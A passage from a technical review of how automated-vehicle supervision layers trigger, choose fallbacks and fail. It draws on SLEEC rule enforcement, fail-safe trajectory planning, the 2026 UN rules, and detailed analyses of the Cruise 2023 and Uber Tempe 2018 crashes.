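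If the car had stayed within 8 m of the cyclist, the cyclist's comfort score would have triggered replanning about five seconds before the driver's. But the car kept stopping and starting, so it probably spent part of the time 8 to 12 m back, where the cyclist's timer stops but the driver's keeps running. The car therefore overtook because of the driver's impatience, even though the cyclist has the shorter tolerance.

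The time limits are also far from settled. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) returns to the same dilemma with limits of 10 seconds for the cyclist and 15 for the driver. With the same curves and threshold, those limits would delay the two triggers to 11.8 and 16.8 seconds.

### What happened when the car overtook

Without the layer, the car stayed behind the cyclist and reached its goal in 35 seconds. It kept to its lane, so the policymaker's score remained at 1, but the driver's score fell almost to zero. With the layer, the car replanned at 11.5 seconds, crossed into the oncoming lane, passed the cyclist and returned to its lane. It reached the goal in 18 seconds, and all the scores recovered to 1.

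The layer therefore interrupted lawful driving and allowed the car to break a traffic rule. The planner normally gives prohibited areas such a high penalty that it avoids them almost as if they were obstacles. After a trigger, it can temporarily reduce that penalty and search for a path through them. This layer can thus relax a constraint on the planner, whereas most of the layers described so far add one.

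That is risky because the lane rule protects oncoming drivers, and they have no score of their own. The policymaker's score represents them only indirectly, since it depends on how far the car crosses the line and is the same whether the lane is empty or a lorry is approaching. The car still has to satisfy separate collision constraints, but the ethical trigger does not depend on whether overtaking is possible. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold cannot capture how a human driver judges oncoming traffic or poor visibility on a hilly road.

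Overtaking has some expert support in the case they chose. Suryana and colleagues report that a clear majority of the automated-driving experts in an earlier study recommended passing the cyclist despite the legal prohibition, in a case where the oncoming lane was visibly empty. *CARE-Drive* tests whether vision-language models respond to human reasons for such decisions. The scene description it gives the models also includes the time to collision with an oncoming vehicle, which the supervision layer's scores leave out. Telling the models explicitly which reasons to consider brought their choices closer to the experts', but the models responded unevenly to different circumstances.

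The supervision experiment covers one scenario, and Suryana and colleagues report a single comparison with no repeated runs. It shows that the trigger works and saves 17 seconds. It doesn't show whether real cyclists or drivers would prefer the result, because the experiment used the same scores to trigger the change and to evaluate the outcome.

It is also an easy case for an interruption. A car following the companion paper's cyclist at 5 km/h can stop within about 0.6 m, assuming the same reaction time and braking as in the left turn. It could stay behind the cyclist indefinitely and still be able to stop, so a late trigger would only cause a delay. The overtake that follows is much harder to interrupt.

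The layer's rule could still trigger replanning in the middle of the overtake. A car passing at the companion paper's speed limit of 30 km/h is within 6.2 m of the cyclist for about 1.7 seconds, and the cyclist's safety score stays below 0.7 throughout. Under this rule, the layer should replan at every step of that period, while the car is beside the cyclist and in the wrong lane. Suryana and colleagues do not explain how the system handles this. A practical version would need different thresholds during an overtake, or a rule that accepts a temporary drop in the score if the car can finish safely.

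The policymaker's score has the opposite problem. In the companion paper's 3.5 m lanes, a car driving along the middle of the oncoming lane is 1.75 m over the centre line and scores 0.705, so the car could stay there without that score ever triggering replanning.

### Whose reason should win

The trigger lets each party demand a new plan, but it does not decide which plan is best. Suryana and colleagues state that it does not resolve conflicts between values. In their experiment, whoever set the planner's costs in effect settled the conflict, since lowering the cost of the oncoming lane favours the driver over the policymaker.

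Suryana and colleagues try to make this choice visible in the companion paper. They average each party's score over a whole trajectory, then take a weighted sum of the averages. They compared four trajectories: staying behind the cyclist, or passing with a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, the small-gap pass scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving the cyclist more weight favoured the large gap, and giving the policymaker more weight favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which trajectory scored highest.

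Surprisingly, equal weights favour the pass that leaves the cyclist least room, probably because of how the scores are shaped. The safety score starts to fall at 8 m, a limit suited to following distance but not to sideways clearance, so it is already very low when the car is alongside. Moving from 1 m to 2 m away raises it only from 0.25 to 0.30. If the extra metre takes the car from 1 m over the centre line to 2 m, the policymaker's score falls from 0.82 to 0.67. The loss in the policymaker's score therefore outweighs the gain in the safety score, although the extra metre could matter a great deal to the cyclist.

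To stop designers from ignoring anyone, the companion paper also multiplies the total by a balance factor, which is 1 when all weights are equal and 0 when any weight is zero. Because the factor depends only on the weights, any given set of weights above zero scales all four totals by the same number, so the factor cannot change which trajectory is selected. Designers can use it to detect lopsided weights, but someone must still choose the weights.

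Better measurements might not settle the choice either. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues that both tracking and tracing face a problem when the relevant reasons do not determine what to do. If the cyclist's comfort and the lane rule have no common scale, the system cannot track a correct balance between them. A designer can still record who chose the weights and why, which at least helps with tracing.

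### Rules with built-in exceptions

A different approach is to write down in advance what the machine should do when a particular concern arises. SLEEC rules, named after social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns, take the form "when, then, unless". Ethicists, lawyers, philosophers and experts in the field of use write them together. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents SLEEC@run.time, a method for enforcing such rules while a system operates.

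One example is a firefighting drone. When a remote operator starts the camera, the drone must sound its alarm, but if a person is nearby, it must fly home instead. A further exception cancels the order to fly home if the temperature is above 35°C, which the designers take as evidence of a fire.

In general, a rule has a condition C₀ with an obligation O₀, followed by exceptions C₁, C₂ and so on, each with its own obligation. The exceptions are nested, so O₁ applies if C₀ and C₁ are true and C₂ is false, and O₂ applies only if C₀, C₁ and C₂ are all true. The temperature therefore affects the drone's obligation only if somebody is nearby.

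The nesting can make an urgent exception depend on less urgent ones. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a care robot that guides patients through exercises. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, the robot encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want to do. If they have a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse, but only when the earlier exceptions also hold. This order avoids unnecessary interruptions, and De Sanctis and colleagues say that the robot's main program should deal with severe physical problems. A rule for a car would have to leave immediate dangers to a safety layer or put them where no other exception can block them.

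The enforcement software runs alongside the robot's own program. It converts sensor readings into the conditions used in the rules, evaluates a formal model of the rules, and translates the resulting obligation into tasks that override the robot's plan. The model is an Abstract State Machine, as in Bombarda and colleagues' highway enforcer, and an operator can replace it with an updated set of rules while the system runs.

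### Respectful, critical and disregarding states

De Sanctis and colleagues divide the ethically relevant states of a system into three regions. In the ethics-respectful region, no rule applies. In the ethics-critical region, a rule applies and the system can still return to a respectful state by carrying out its obligations. In the ethics-disregarding region, the behaviour is unacceptable and the system cannot return to a respectful state. A system is "ethics enforceable" if, after any change of state, carrying out some set of obligations would return it to the respectful region.

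A system can reach the disregarding region because it has no rules, because its rules are incomplete or because it fails to carry out an obligation. The enforcer cannot detect a missing rule while the system is running, since a situation that no rule covers triggers nothing and looks the same as good behaviour. The guarantee therefore depends on people anticipating every relevant situation.

For a car, the boundary between the critical and disregarding regions also depends on speed. Suppose the car in the left turn is 5 m from the oncoming lane when a rule requires it to stop short of the lane. It can comply at 5 m/s but not at 8 m/s. If no other response would restore an acceptable state at the higher speed, the car is in the ethical counterpart of an inevitable collision state.

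A car would be ethics enforceable only if the rules limited its speed before a turn, or forbade the turn, whenever a foreseeable change could leave it with an obligation it could not fulfil. Runtime enforcement therefore still needs a strict check at planning time.

### How the enforcer performed on a care robot

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the nine care-robot rules in 750 cases with random combinations of conditions, and the enforcer produced the expected obligation every time. They had derived the expected answers from the meaning of the same rules, so the result shows that the software applies the rules correctly. They also asked four academics, all of whom had published on SLEEC methods, whether the rules themselves were right, and the academics suggested several changes.

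The test program simulated the robot's sensors and actions, so delays and obstacles never caused an obligation to fail. De Sanctis and colleagues also tried the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, which responded correctly.

On average, the obligation arrived 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds. The rules ran on a workstation connected to a small robot by Wi-Fi. Evaluating the formal model took only 1.7 milliseconds on average. Passing messages and preparing data took most of the remaining time, and engineers could probably speed up these steps in a car.

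The 104-millisecond maximum excludes some delays. The component that analyses the conditions once took 297 milliseconds, but De Sanctis and colleagues leave such delays out of the total when no obligation results, because the robot is not waiting for anything. In a car, a new hazard might appear during the analysis and have to wait for it to finish. At 8 metres per second, the car would travel 2.4 m in 297 milliseconds.

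In tests on 110 artificial rule sets, the time to evaluate the model grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It averaged about 15 milliseconds for a set the size of "Autocar", a published set of 39 driving rules, and could approach 300 milliseconds for around 300 clauses. The Highway Code program described earlier is much faster despite having over 300 rules, so a large rule book need not be slow if the software finds the relevant rules efficiently.

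### A driving rule in the same form

A SLEEC rule for the left turn might deal with a pedestrian who steps onto a crossing in the side road after the car has begun to turn:

> WHEN a pedestrian steps onto the crossing, THEN stop before the crossing
>
> UNLESS the car would then block the oncoming lane and a vehicle is approaching, IN WHICH CASE stop before the oncoming lane
>
> UNLESS the car can no longer stop before the oncoming lane, IN WHICH CASE stop before the crossing and sound the horn

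The last obligation leaves the passengers exposed to the oncoming vehicle to protect the pedestrian. This is an ethical judgement that people can read, dispute and change before the car faces the situation. Unlike the scores for the cyclist, the rule also specifies what the car should do instead of its original manoeuvre.

The care robot can observe most of its conditions directly, such as whether a patient is exercising, but the car has to predict whether it can still stop before the oncoming lane, based on speed, reaction time and grip. With the values used earlier, a car travelling at 8 metres per second can no longer stop in time once it is less than 7.7 m from the lane. If the enforcer adds its maximum delay of 104 milliseconds to the reaction time, that distance increases to 8.6 m. A wet road would increase it further, and the rule would produce the wrong order if the software assumed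 a dry road.

Small errors near that limit could also make the order switch back and forth. Suppose the car starts braking 8 m from the lane, where it has only about 0.3 m to spare. An inaccurate speed reading then indicates that it can't stop in time, so under the rule it continues to the crossing. A corrected reading 0.2 seconds later switches the order back to stopping before the lane, but the car has meanwhile travelled up to 1.6 m without braking and can no longer do so. A care robot loses almost nothing by hesitating between two messages, but a car needs a margin around the limit or a rule that commits it to braking once it has begun.

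De Sanctis and colleagues also require the system to be "quiescent", or stable enough for its behaviour to change safely, before it carries out an obligation. A care robot can reach such a state by finishing a sentence or standing still, but a car halfway across a lane cannot pause, and waiting until the turn is over would defeat the purpose of the rule. A layer that acts only from a stable state may be inactive during a manoeuvre, as Bombarda and colleagues' enforcer is during lane changes. Designers would have to define quiescence for a moving car, for example as any state from which the controller can smoothly join the replacement trajectory.

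SLEEC rules can include deadlines with a backup obligation. For instance, the care robot must wake a sleeping patient within five minutes or alert a nurse, although the prototype on the humanoid robot does not yet enforce time limits. The robot can still call the nurse after the five minutes have passed. In the turn, the deadline depends on the car's speed, and at 8 metres per second the enforcer could use more than a third of the 0.28 seconds available from the 10 m mark. The car must also still be able to carry out the backup obligation when the deadline expires. The layer would therefore have to use the car's current motion to calculate both the deadline and whether the backup will still be possible, instead of reading a fixed time from the rule.

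## Choosing what the car does instead

After a layer interrupts a manoeuvre, the fallback it chooses can also cause harm. Designers usually aim for a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop on the road shoulder. Zheng and colleagues count a fail-safe policy as valid only if the car reaches such a condition in finite time, stays in it, and meets the safety constraints at every step on the way. The last requirement is often the hardest to meet when the car is part-way through a manoeuvre.

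### Braking, going back and going on

Braking in lane is the simplest fallback because it needs no free space beside the car. It is safe if the car can stop before it reaches the danger and the driver behind has room to stop too. It adds harm if the car stops in somebody's path, as in the left turn from 5 m, or if a driver following closely cannot react in time. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, recalled its software because unexpected braking could cause a rear-end collision, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*.

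The harder the ego vehicle brakes, the more room the driver behind needs to avoid a collision. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h), and the follower takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The follower needs a gap of 21 m if the ego vehicle also brakes at 6 m/s², but only about 7 m if it brakes at 3 m/s². The gentler braking doubles the ego vehicle's stopping distance from 16 m to 33 m, so only a layer that interrupts early can use it.

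A car that is changing lanes or overtaking can sometimes return to its original lane. This is safe while the space it left is still free and the car is not moving sideways too fast to turn back. Drivers behind tend to close up when a car moves out of their way, so the layer has to keep checking the old lane after the car has begun to leave it. Returning adds harm if another vehicle has moved into the space, or if the cyclist or car being overtaken is now alongside.

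During an overtake on a two-way road, this option quickly becomes worse than going on. Suppose the ego vehicle is passing at 20 m/s, the slower car is travelling at 15 m/s, and their front bumpers are level. Both cars are 4.5 m long, and the ego vehicle needs a 2 m margin before it can move across. These figures leave out the sideways movement, which both options require.

| Option | Time until the ego vehicle can move across | Gap to an oncoming car at 20 m/s that closes in that time |
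|---|---|---|
| Hold speed and pull in ahead | 1.3 s | 52 m |
| Brake at 4 m/s² and pull in behind | 3.4 s | 114 m |

Braking takes longer than completing the overtake because the ego vehicle keeps moving further ahead of the car it is overtaking until it has lost its speed advantage. A layer that always treated "abort" as the cautious choice would more than double the time spent in the oncoming lane. If the oncoming car is too close for either option, the ego vehicle needs help from the other drivers or a clear verge to pull onto.

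Finishing the manoeuvre faster is safe if the way out is clear and the car has the power and tyre grip to do it, but the gain is often small. After 1.3 seconds, a car that accelerates from 8 metres per second at 2 metres per second squared is only 1.7 metres further on than it would have been at constant speed. It is also travelling at 10.6 metres per second, with about three-quarters more kinetic energy. If a pedestrian is crossing at the far side, the higher speed may add more risk than the extra 1.7 metres removes.

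### Pulling over

Stopping beside the road is usually better than stopping in a live lane because it takes the car out of traffic. To get there, the car has to keep moving, perhaps with a failed sensor, and cross space that other people may be using. It therefore needs a free place to stop and enough working equipment to reach it.

Krook, Svensson and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor*, built a supervisor, a program that decides when a vehicle should do this. Their test vehicle drives itself by road from one parking area to another. In normal operation, the supervisor switches between modes for waiting, leaving the first parking area, driving on the road and entering the second parking area. If satellite positioning fails or a path planner finds no route, the supervisor switches to a safe-stop mode. If the safe-stop planner also fails, the supervisor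 triggers emergency braking.

The safe-stop planner uses a library of stopping trajectories that engineers computed in advance. It selects those that suit the current speed, discards any that would hit something, and picks the best of the rest based on where the vehicle would stop and how long it would take to stop. This is quick because the planner doesn't have to calculate a new trajectory.

Krook and colleagues checked the supervisor with the SPIN model checker, which found no violation of their requirements. In the model, the vehicle always eventually stops, never drives past the end of a known path and makes a safe stop only after an error. A positioning failure always leads to a safe stop or an emergency stop. The proofs took 247 seconds in total. To test the model itself, they also gave SPIN the false claim that the vehicle never reaches its goal, and SPIN found a counterexample in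 0.6 seconds. They needed this test because a model in which the vehicle never moves could also meet several of the requirements.

One of the formulas printed in the paper may be weaker than the requirement it represents, which is that the vehicle should make an emergency stop only if the safe-stop planner has failed. If "and" binds more tightly than "or", as is usual, the formula also allows an emergency stop after a positioning failure when the safe-stop planner has not failed. The paper may simply be missing a pair of brackets.

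The proof covers the switching between modes. It assumes that the emergency brake can always stop the vehicle and models only the vehicle's progress along its path, so it cannot establish that a stop is safe for surrounding traffic. To test the complete system, Krook and colleagues simulated a positioning failure while the vehicle was on the road. The vehicle stopped outside the active lanes in simulation, and the real research vehicle also stopped beside the road. These tests involved one kind of fault, and the supervisor does not respond to hazards such as an oncoming car that speeds up.

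Changing the supervisor also means repeating much of the work. Krook, Kianfar and Fabian (2020) point out in *Formal Synthesis of Safe Stop Tactical Planners for an Automated Vehicle* that engineers had to write the formal model by hand, separately from the software. If they change one and forget the other, the proof is no longer valid. This later paper tries tools that generate the planner directly from its requirements, though these also have drawbacks.

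In the 2019 design, a vehicle that has made a safe or emergency stop cannot drive again until somebody has repaired it and restarted its software. This can leave the vehicle blocking a lane, but it also prevents the software from moving it because of a mistaken judgement.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A driverless Cruise car in San Francisco made such a mistake after it had stopped. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), a human-driven vehicle in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her to the ground directly in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car steered right and braked hard but still struck her. It stopped, then tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged her forward.

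Cruise's software decided what the car should do after a collision based on the kind of road user involved, the location of the impact and its apparent severity. In many cases the car would pull over, and in others it would stay where it was. This time the software misclassified a frontal collision as a side collision and told the car to pull over.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports further errors found by Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate. The woman had dropped out of view of the lidar object detection, but her feet and lower legs remained visible to a wide-angle camera until the final stop. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track her. The car also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Pulling over therefore offered little benefit, and the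 car did so after losing track of the person it would injure.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise says one of the department's reasons was that the company failed to disclose that the car had dragged the pedestrian in a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days after the suspension.

The recall covered 950 driving systems and changed the software that detects collisions and selects the response. Cruise said a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October. It installed the update in its supervised test cars and committed to installing it in its driverless cars before they returned to the road. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that, without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

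Neither recall document gives the new rule for choosing between staying and pulling over. Correcting how the software classified this crash would not be enough if another unusual collision could produce the same error. A more cautious rule would require positive evidence that nobody is under or against the car before it moves again. The car would then sometimes block a lane unnecessarily, but that is usually much less harmful than dragging somebody. The rule would need exceptions for places where staying is also dangerous, such as a railway crossing.

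### Handing over to a human

The car can hand over control only if someone in it can drive. The handover is safe if that person has time to understand the situation and the car remains under control until they take over. The design by Alves and colleagues leaves open the possibility that the software stops driving before the person starts, which would add harm.

Some research systems therefore treat the driver as fallible and check whether a handover is feasible before attempting it. Zheng and colleagues describe shared-control designs that estimate the driver's intentions and the current risk, and transfer control only when the situation exceeds what the automation can handle. Another design, for tyre blowouts, gives the driver less influence over the steering the more panicked they are, because a violent turn of the wheel can destabilise the car.

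Handover makes more sense as a second step when a manoeuvre has turned dangerous. The car can first brake or clear the junction, then hold a stable course while it asks the driver to take over, and stop if they do not respond.

### Fail-safe trajectories

The safe-stop planner that Krook and colleagues used starts searching for an emergency manoeuvre only after something has gone wrong. If it finds none, the vehicle brakes, probably in an active lane. They suggest storing emergency manoeuvres from earlier moments, so that one is available when a new search fails.

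An earlier paper, Magdici and Althoff's *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a planner that plans for the most likely movements of the surrounding traffic but always keeps a stored emergency manoeuvre that can stop the car without a collision. Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* develops this into a method that can check the output of any planner.

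The planner proposes a trajectory based on what other road users will most likely do. The layer then finds the last point on that trajectory from which the car can still escape, whatever other road users lawfully do, as in the deadline that Magdici and colleagues compute. It calculates an escape from that point, called a fail-safe trajectory, which ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely.

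The car may follow the proposed trajectory only as far as that last point, and only if the layer finds such an escape. While the car drives this stretch, the layer tries to verify a new stretch with its own escape. If the layer fails, the car follows the old escape, much as it would under a predictive safety filter. The safety proof is by induction. The car begins at a standstill, which counts as safe, and it always keeps one verified escape until it has another.

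This moves part of the interruption problem back into planning, because the layer computes an emergency response before the car enters that stretch of road instead of during the emergency. In the left turn, the car would wait for a longer gap in case the oncoming driver accelerates.

To find an escape, the layer first tests whether braking alone is enough, and considers swerving into another lane only if it is not. Swerving can work later than braking at higher speeds. For a stationary obstacle, with reaction time δ, braking at a and swerving at sideways acceleration a_s across a distance w, the two distances are

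braking: vδ + v²/2a

swerving: v(δ + √(2w/a_s))

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, but swerving distance grows only in proportion to it. Pek and Althoff used a delay δ of 0.3 s, a braking deceleration a of 4 m/s², a sideways acceleration a_s of 8 m/s² and a sideways distance w of 3.5 m. With these values, swerving needs less room than braking above about 7.5 m/s (27 km/h). At 12.5 m/s, swerving needs 15.4 m and braking needs 23.3 m. If the car may brake harder, at 6 m/s², the crossover rises to about 11 m/s. The swerving formula stops while the car still has considerable sideways speed, so the full trajectory needs additional room to straighten out.

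Pek and Althoff ran 127 experiments with a BMW 7-series car, and the car avoided a collision in all of them. In one, they replaced the normal planner with a deliberately bad one that chose random speeds and weaved. The car accelerated to about 10 metres per second towards a foam dummy vehicle, and the layer stopped it just in front. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked, and the real car swerved onto the shoulder. Swerving could begin one time step, or 0.25 seconds, later than braking. In the three experiments described in detail, verification took between 13 and 26 milliseconds. The tests show that a real car can follow the calculated escapes, though the moving hazards were partly or wholly simulated.

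To find out how often the layer would intervene in ordinary traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded a human driver on four trips along a 17 km route near Munich. They ran the layer on the recordings afterwards and reported the trip with the most interventions. Of 6,157 checks, 101 failed and would have started a fail-safe trajectory. They examined each one by hand. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

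| Reason for the failed check | Number | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| The sensors left too much uncertainty | 18 | Justified |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Justified |
| The prediction lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | Needless |
| The software failed to calculate an escape | 14 | Needless |
| A vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | Needless |

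Slightly more than half of the interventions were therefore needless. The share would be larger if uncertainty alone did not count as a good reason to intervene. The numbers are counts of checks rather than separate events. All seven checks in the last row came from one vehicle entering a parking area. The longest needless intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. The test used a recorded drive, so it could not show how traffic behind the car would have responded.

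The guarantee depends on the sensors detecting obstacles as soon as they come into view and on other road users obeying the law. Like the earlier method by Magdici and colleagues, the method leaves out vehicles behind the car in its own lane. Pek and Althoff present the result as assurance that the car will not cause an accident, and that after any collision its makers could show that somebody else broke the rules. Zheng and colleagues raise the harder case in which others break the rules and the fail-safe manoeuvre itself provokes the collision.

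The layer also waits until the last moment when an escape is possible. This avoids many interruptions, but the remaining escape manoeuvres are sharper, which increases the danger to anyone following closely.

### Keeping two ways open

The January 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues finds that researchers now treat faults inside the car differently from uncertainty about other people. If a sensor breaks, the car should switch immediately to a prepared response. In one tested "blind safe stop", the car loses all external positioning and brings itself to a stop with only its wheel-speed and steering sensors. When the uncertainty is about other drivers, switching immediately to the worst-case response can leave the car frozen in traffic, so researchers increasingly use the proactive design described earlier, with a branch of the plan for each thing that might happen.

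Suppose the ego vehicle is starting a lane change while another car approaches in the target lane. In one branch of its plan, the other driver makes room and the ego vehicle completes the change; in the other, the driver speeds up and the ego vehicle moves back. Until the sensors can distinguish the two cases, the planner must use the same commands in both branches, because the plan cannot depend on information the vehicle does not yet have.

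The planner also requires every branch to satisfy the safety constraints. It may give an unlikely branch little weight when it compares comfort or travel time, but no branch may include a collision, however unlikely that branch is. A fail-safe trajectory is an escape from a plan made for the most likely future, whereas a branching planner chooses its first moves to suit both futures. For instance, it might have the car move sideways more slowly so that returning remains easy.

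The protection covers only the futures included in the plan. The number of branches grows quickly with the number of road users and the length of the plan, so planners have to leave some out, possibly including the one that occurs. Recent systems run in tens of milliseconds in dense traffic with hidden road users. To prevent a collision just after the plan ends, a designer can require each branch to end in a state from which the car can stay safe, as Pek and Althoff do.

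At some point the planner has to treat the other driver's choice as settled. Zheng and colleagues give the example of doing so once one choice has a probability above 0.95. Even with accurate probabilities, a judgement made right at that threshold would be wrong one time in twenty, so the car still needs a layer that can reverse it. A moment of commitment fixed in advance may make the car too cautious when the other driver's intention is already obvious, or make it commit before the intention is clear. Newer methods therefore adjust that moment during the drive.

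Branches can also give the car time for slower reasoning. In one system in the review, a fast test flags unfamiliar scenes. A large language model then works out how to respond, while the planner keeps several fallback trajectories feasible during the delay. The researchers tested this in a driving simulator and on drones during landing. The approach is promising for models that are too slow for direct control, but it works only if the unusual scene appears early enough for the car to wait.

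### The UN rules

Zheng and colleagues note that research designs rarely connect their formal definitions of a safe fallback to the minimal risk conditions that regulators define. This connection matters more now that the UN forum that harmonises vehicle standards has approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The vote took place on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

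The forum adopted two instruments. One is a UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, for approving vehicles with automated driving systems. It covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle legislation. The other is a global technical regulation under a separate 1998 agreement. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing from before the vote, says that each party to that agreement implements such a regulation through its own domestic process, so its adoption in June did not by itself change the law in those countries.

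Both instruments rest on a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. Under the proposed global technical regulation, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a manufacturer must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the car can safely perform the entire driving task. It must also monitor its cars after release and report on them. For a lane change that turns dangerous, the safety case would have to cover the car's choice between going back, going on and stopping, including cases where each option makes matters worse.

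The UN Regulation also contains fallback requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles amended them in June after reviewing the version circulated in April. An engineer who designed a fallback to the April text would need to check it against the adopted one. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules, but its advocacy director, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, calls them the beginning of an evolving framework and cautions against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

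## Late, missed and needless interruptions

Even with a sound trigger and a good fallback, a layer can interrupt too late, fail to interrupt at all, or stop a manoeuvre that would have ended without harm. An engineer can usually use the car's log to tell these failures apart, but the log has to record when the sensors first detected each object, how the software classified it, when the layer triggered, and which component controlled the brakes.

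In a late interruption, the trigger comes after the last point to interrupt. An engineer can calculate that point afterwards from the recorded paths, as Yan and colleagues do. When an interruption is missed, the log shows the harm but no trigger. If the object is missing from the perception data, detection failed. Otherwise, the fault lies in the classification, the prediction or the trigger itself.

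Needless interruptions are harder to identify because, once the car has braked, the log doesn't contain what would have happened otherwise. Someone has to simulate the scene without the intervention or examine it by hand, as Pek and Althoff did with their 101 failed checks.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, with a human operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives this timeline from the car's log:

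| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
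| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's path; an emergency, but the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
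| 0.02 | 63 km/h | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software never classified her as one. Its design did not account for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her tracking history. It then had no velocity for her, so it usually treated her as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build a history, it predicted that she would follow her lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's path until the last second and a half, although she was walking across the road the whole time.

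Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car at this speed needs about 42 m to stop. The last moment when braking could have stopped the car in time was therefore a little over two seconds before impact, more than three seconds after the first detection. At that point the software still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

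The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking beyond either limit. The software then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it verified the hazard and searched for another path. It did not alert the operator at the start of this second. After that second, the software would brake if braking within the limits could prevent a collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, and it would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

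This procedure was logically flawed because a situation that already requires more braking than permitted will require even more a second later. The software could therefore avoid a collision after the delay only if the hazard had eased.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was roughly 22 m from the pedestrian when the emergency began. Police estimated that it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. Braking that hard from 0.2 seconds after the emergency began would have reduced the impact speed to about 30 km/h or less. If only the one-second delay had been removed, braking would still have built up at the permitted rate, and the car would have hit her at more than 50 km/h.

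The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, but she was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB names her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

### Why Uber delayed the brakes

Uber introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. The NTSB does not attribute these crashes to needless braking, but they show that rear-end collisions were a realistic risk for this fleet.

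A fixed delay manages that risk poorly because it lasts one second whether the car has five seconds left or one. The car could instead brake gently while it checks whether the hazard is real. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at 3 metres per second squared for one second, a false alarm slows it by only 3 metres per second. If the hazard is real, the car needs about 9 metres less to stop than if it had waited.

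The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. According to both companies, the two systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one.

Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 variations, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, so this is a favourable estimate. The Volvo system would have braked only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so most of its advantage came from braking hard at once.

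After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own software was driving. Uber told investigators that the new software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019), but the company made this estimate already knowing the details of the crash.

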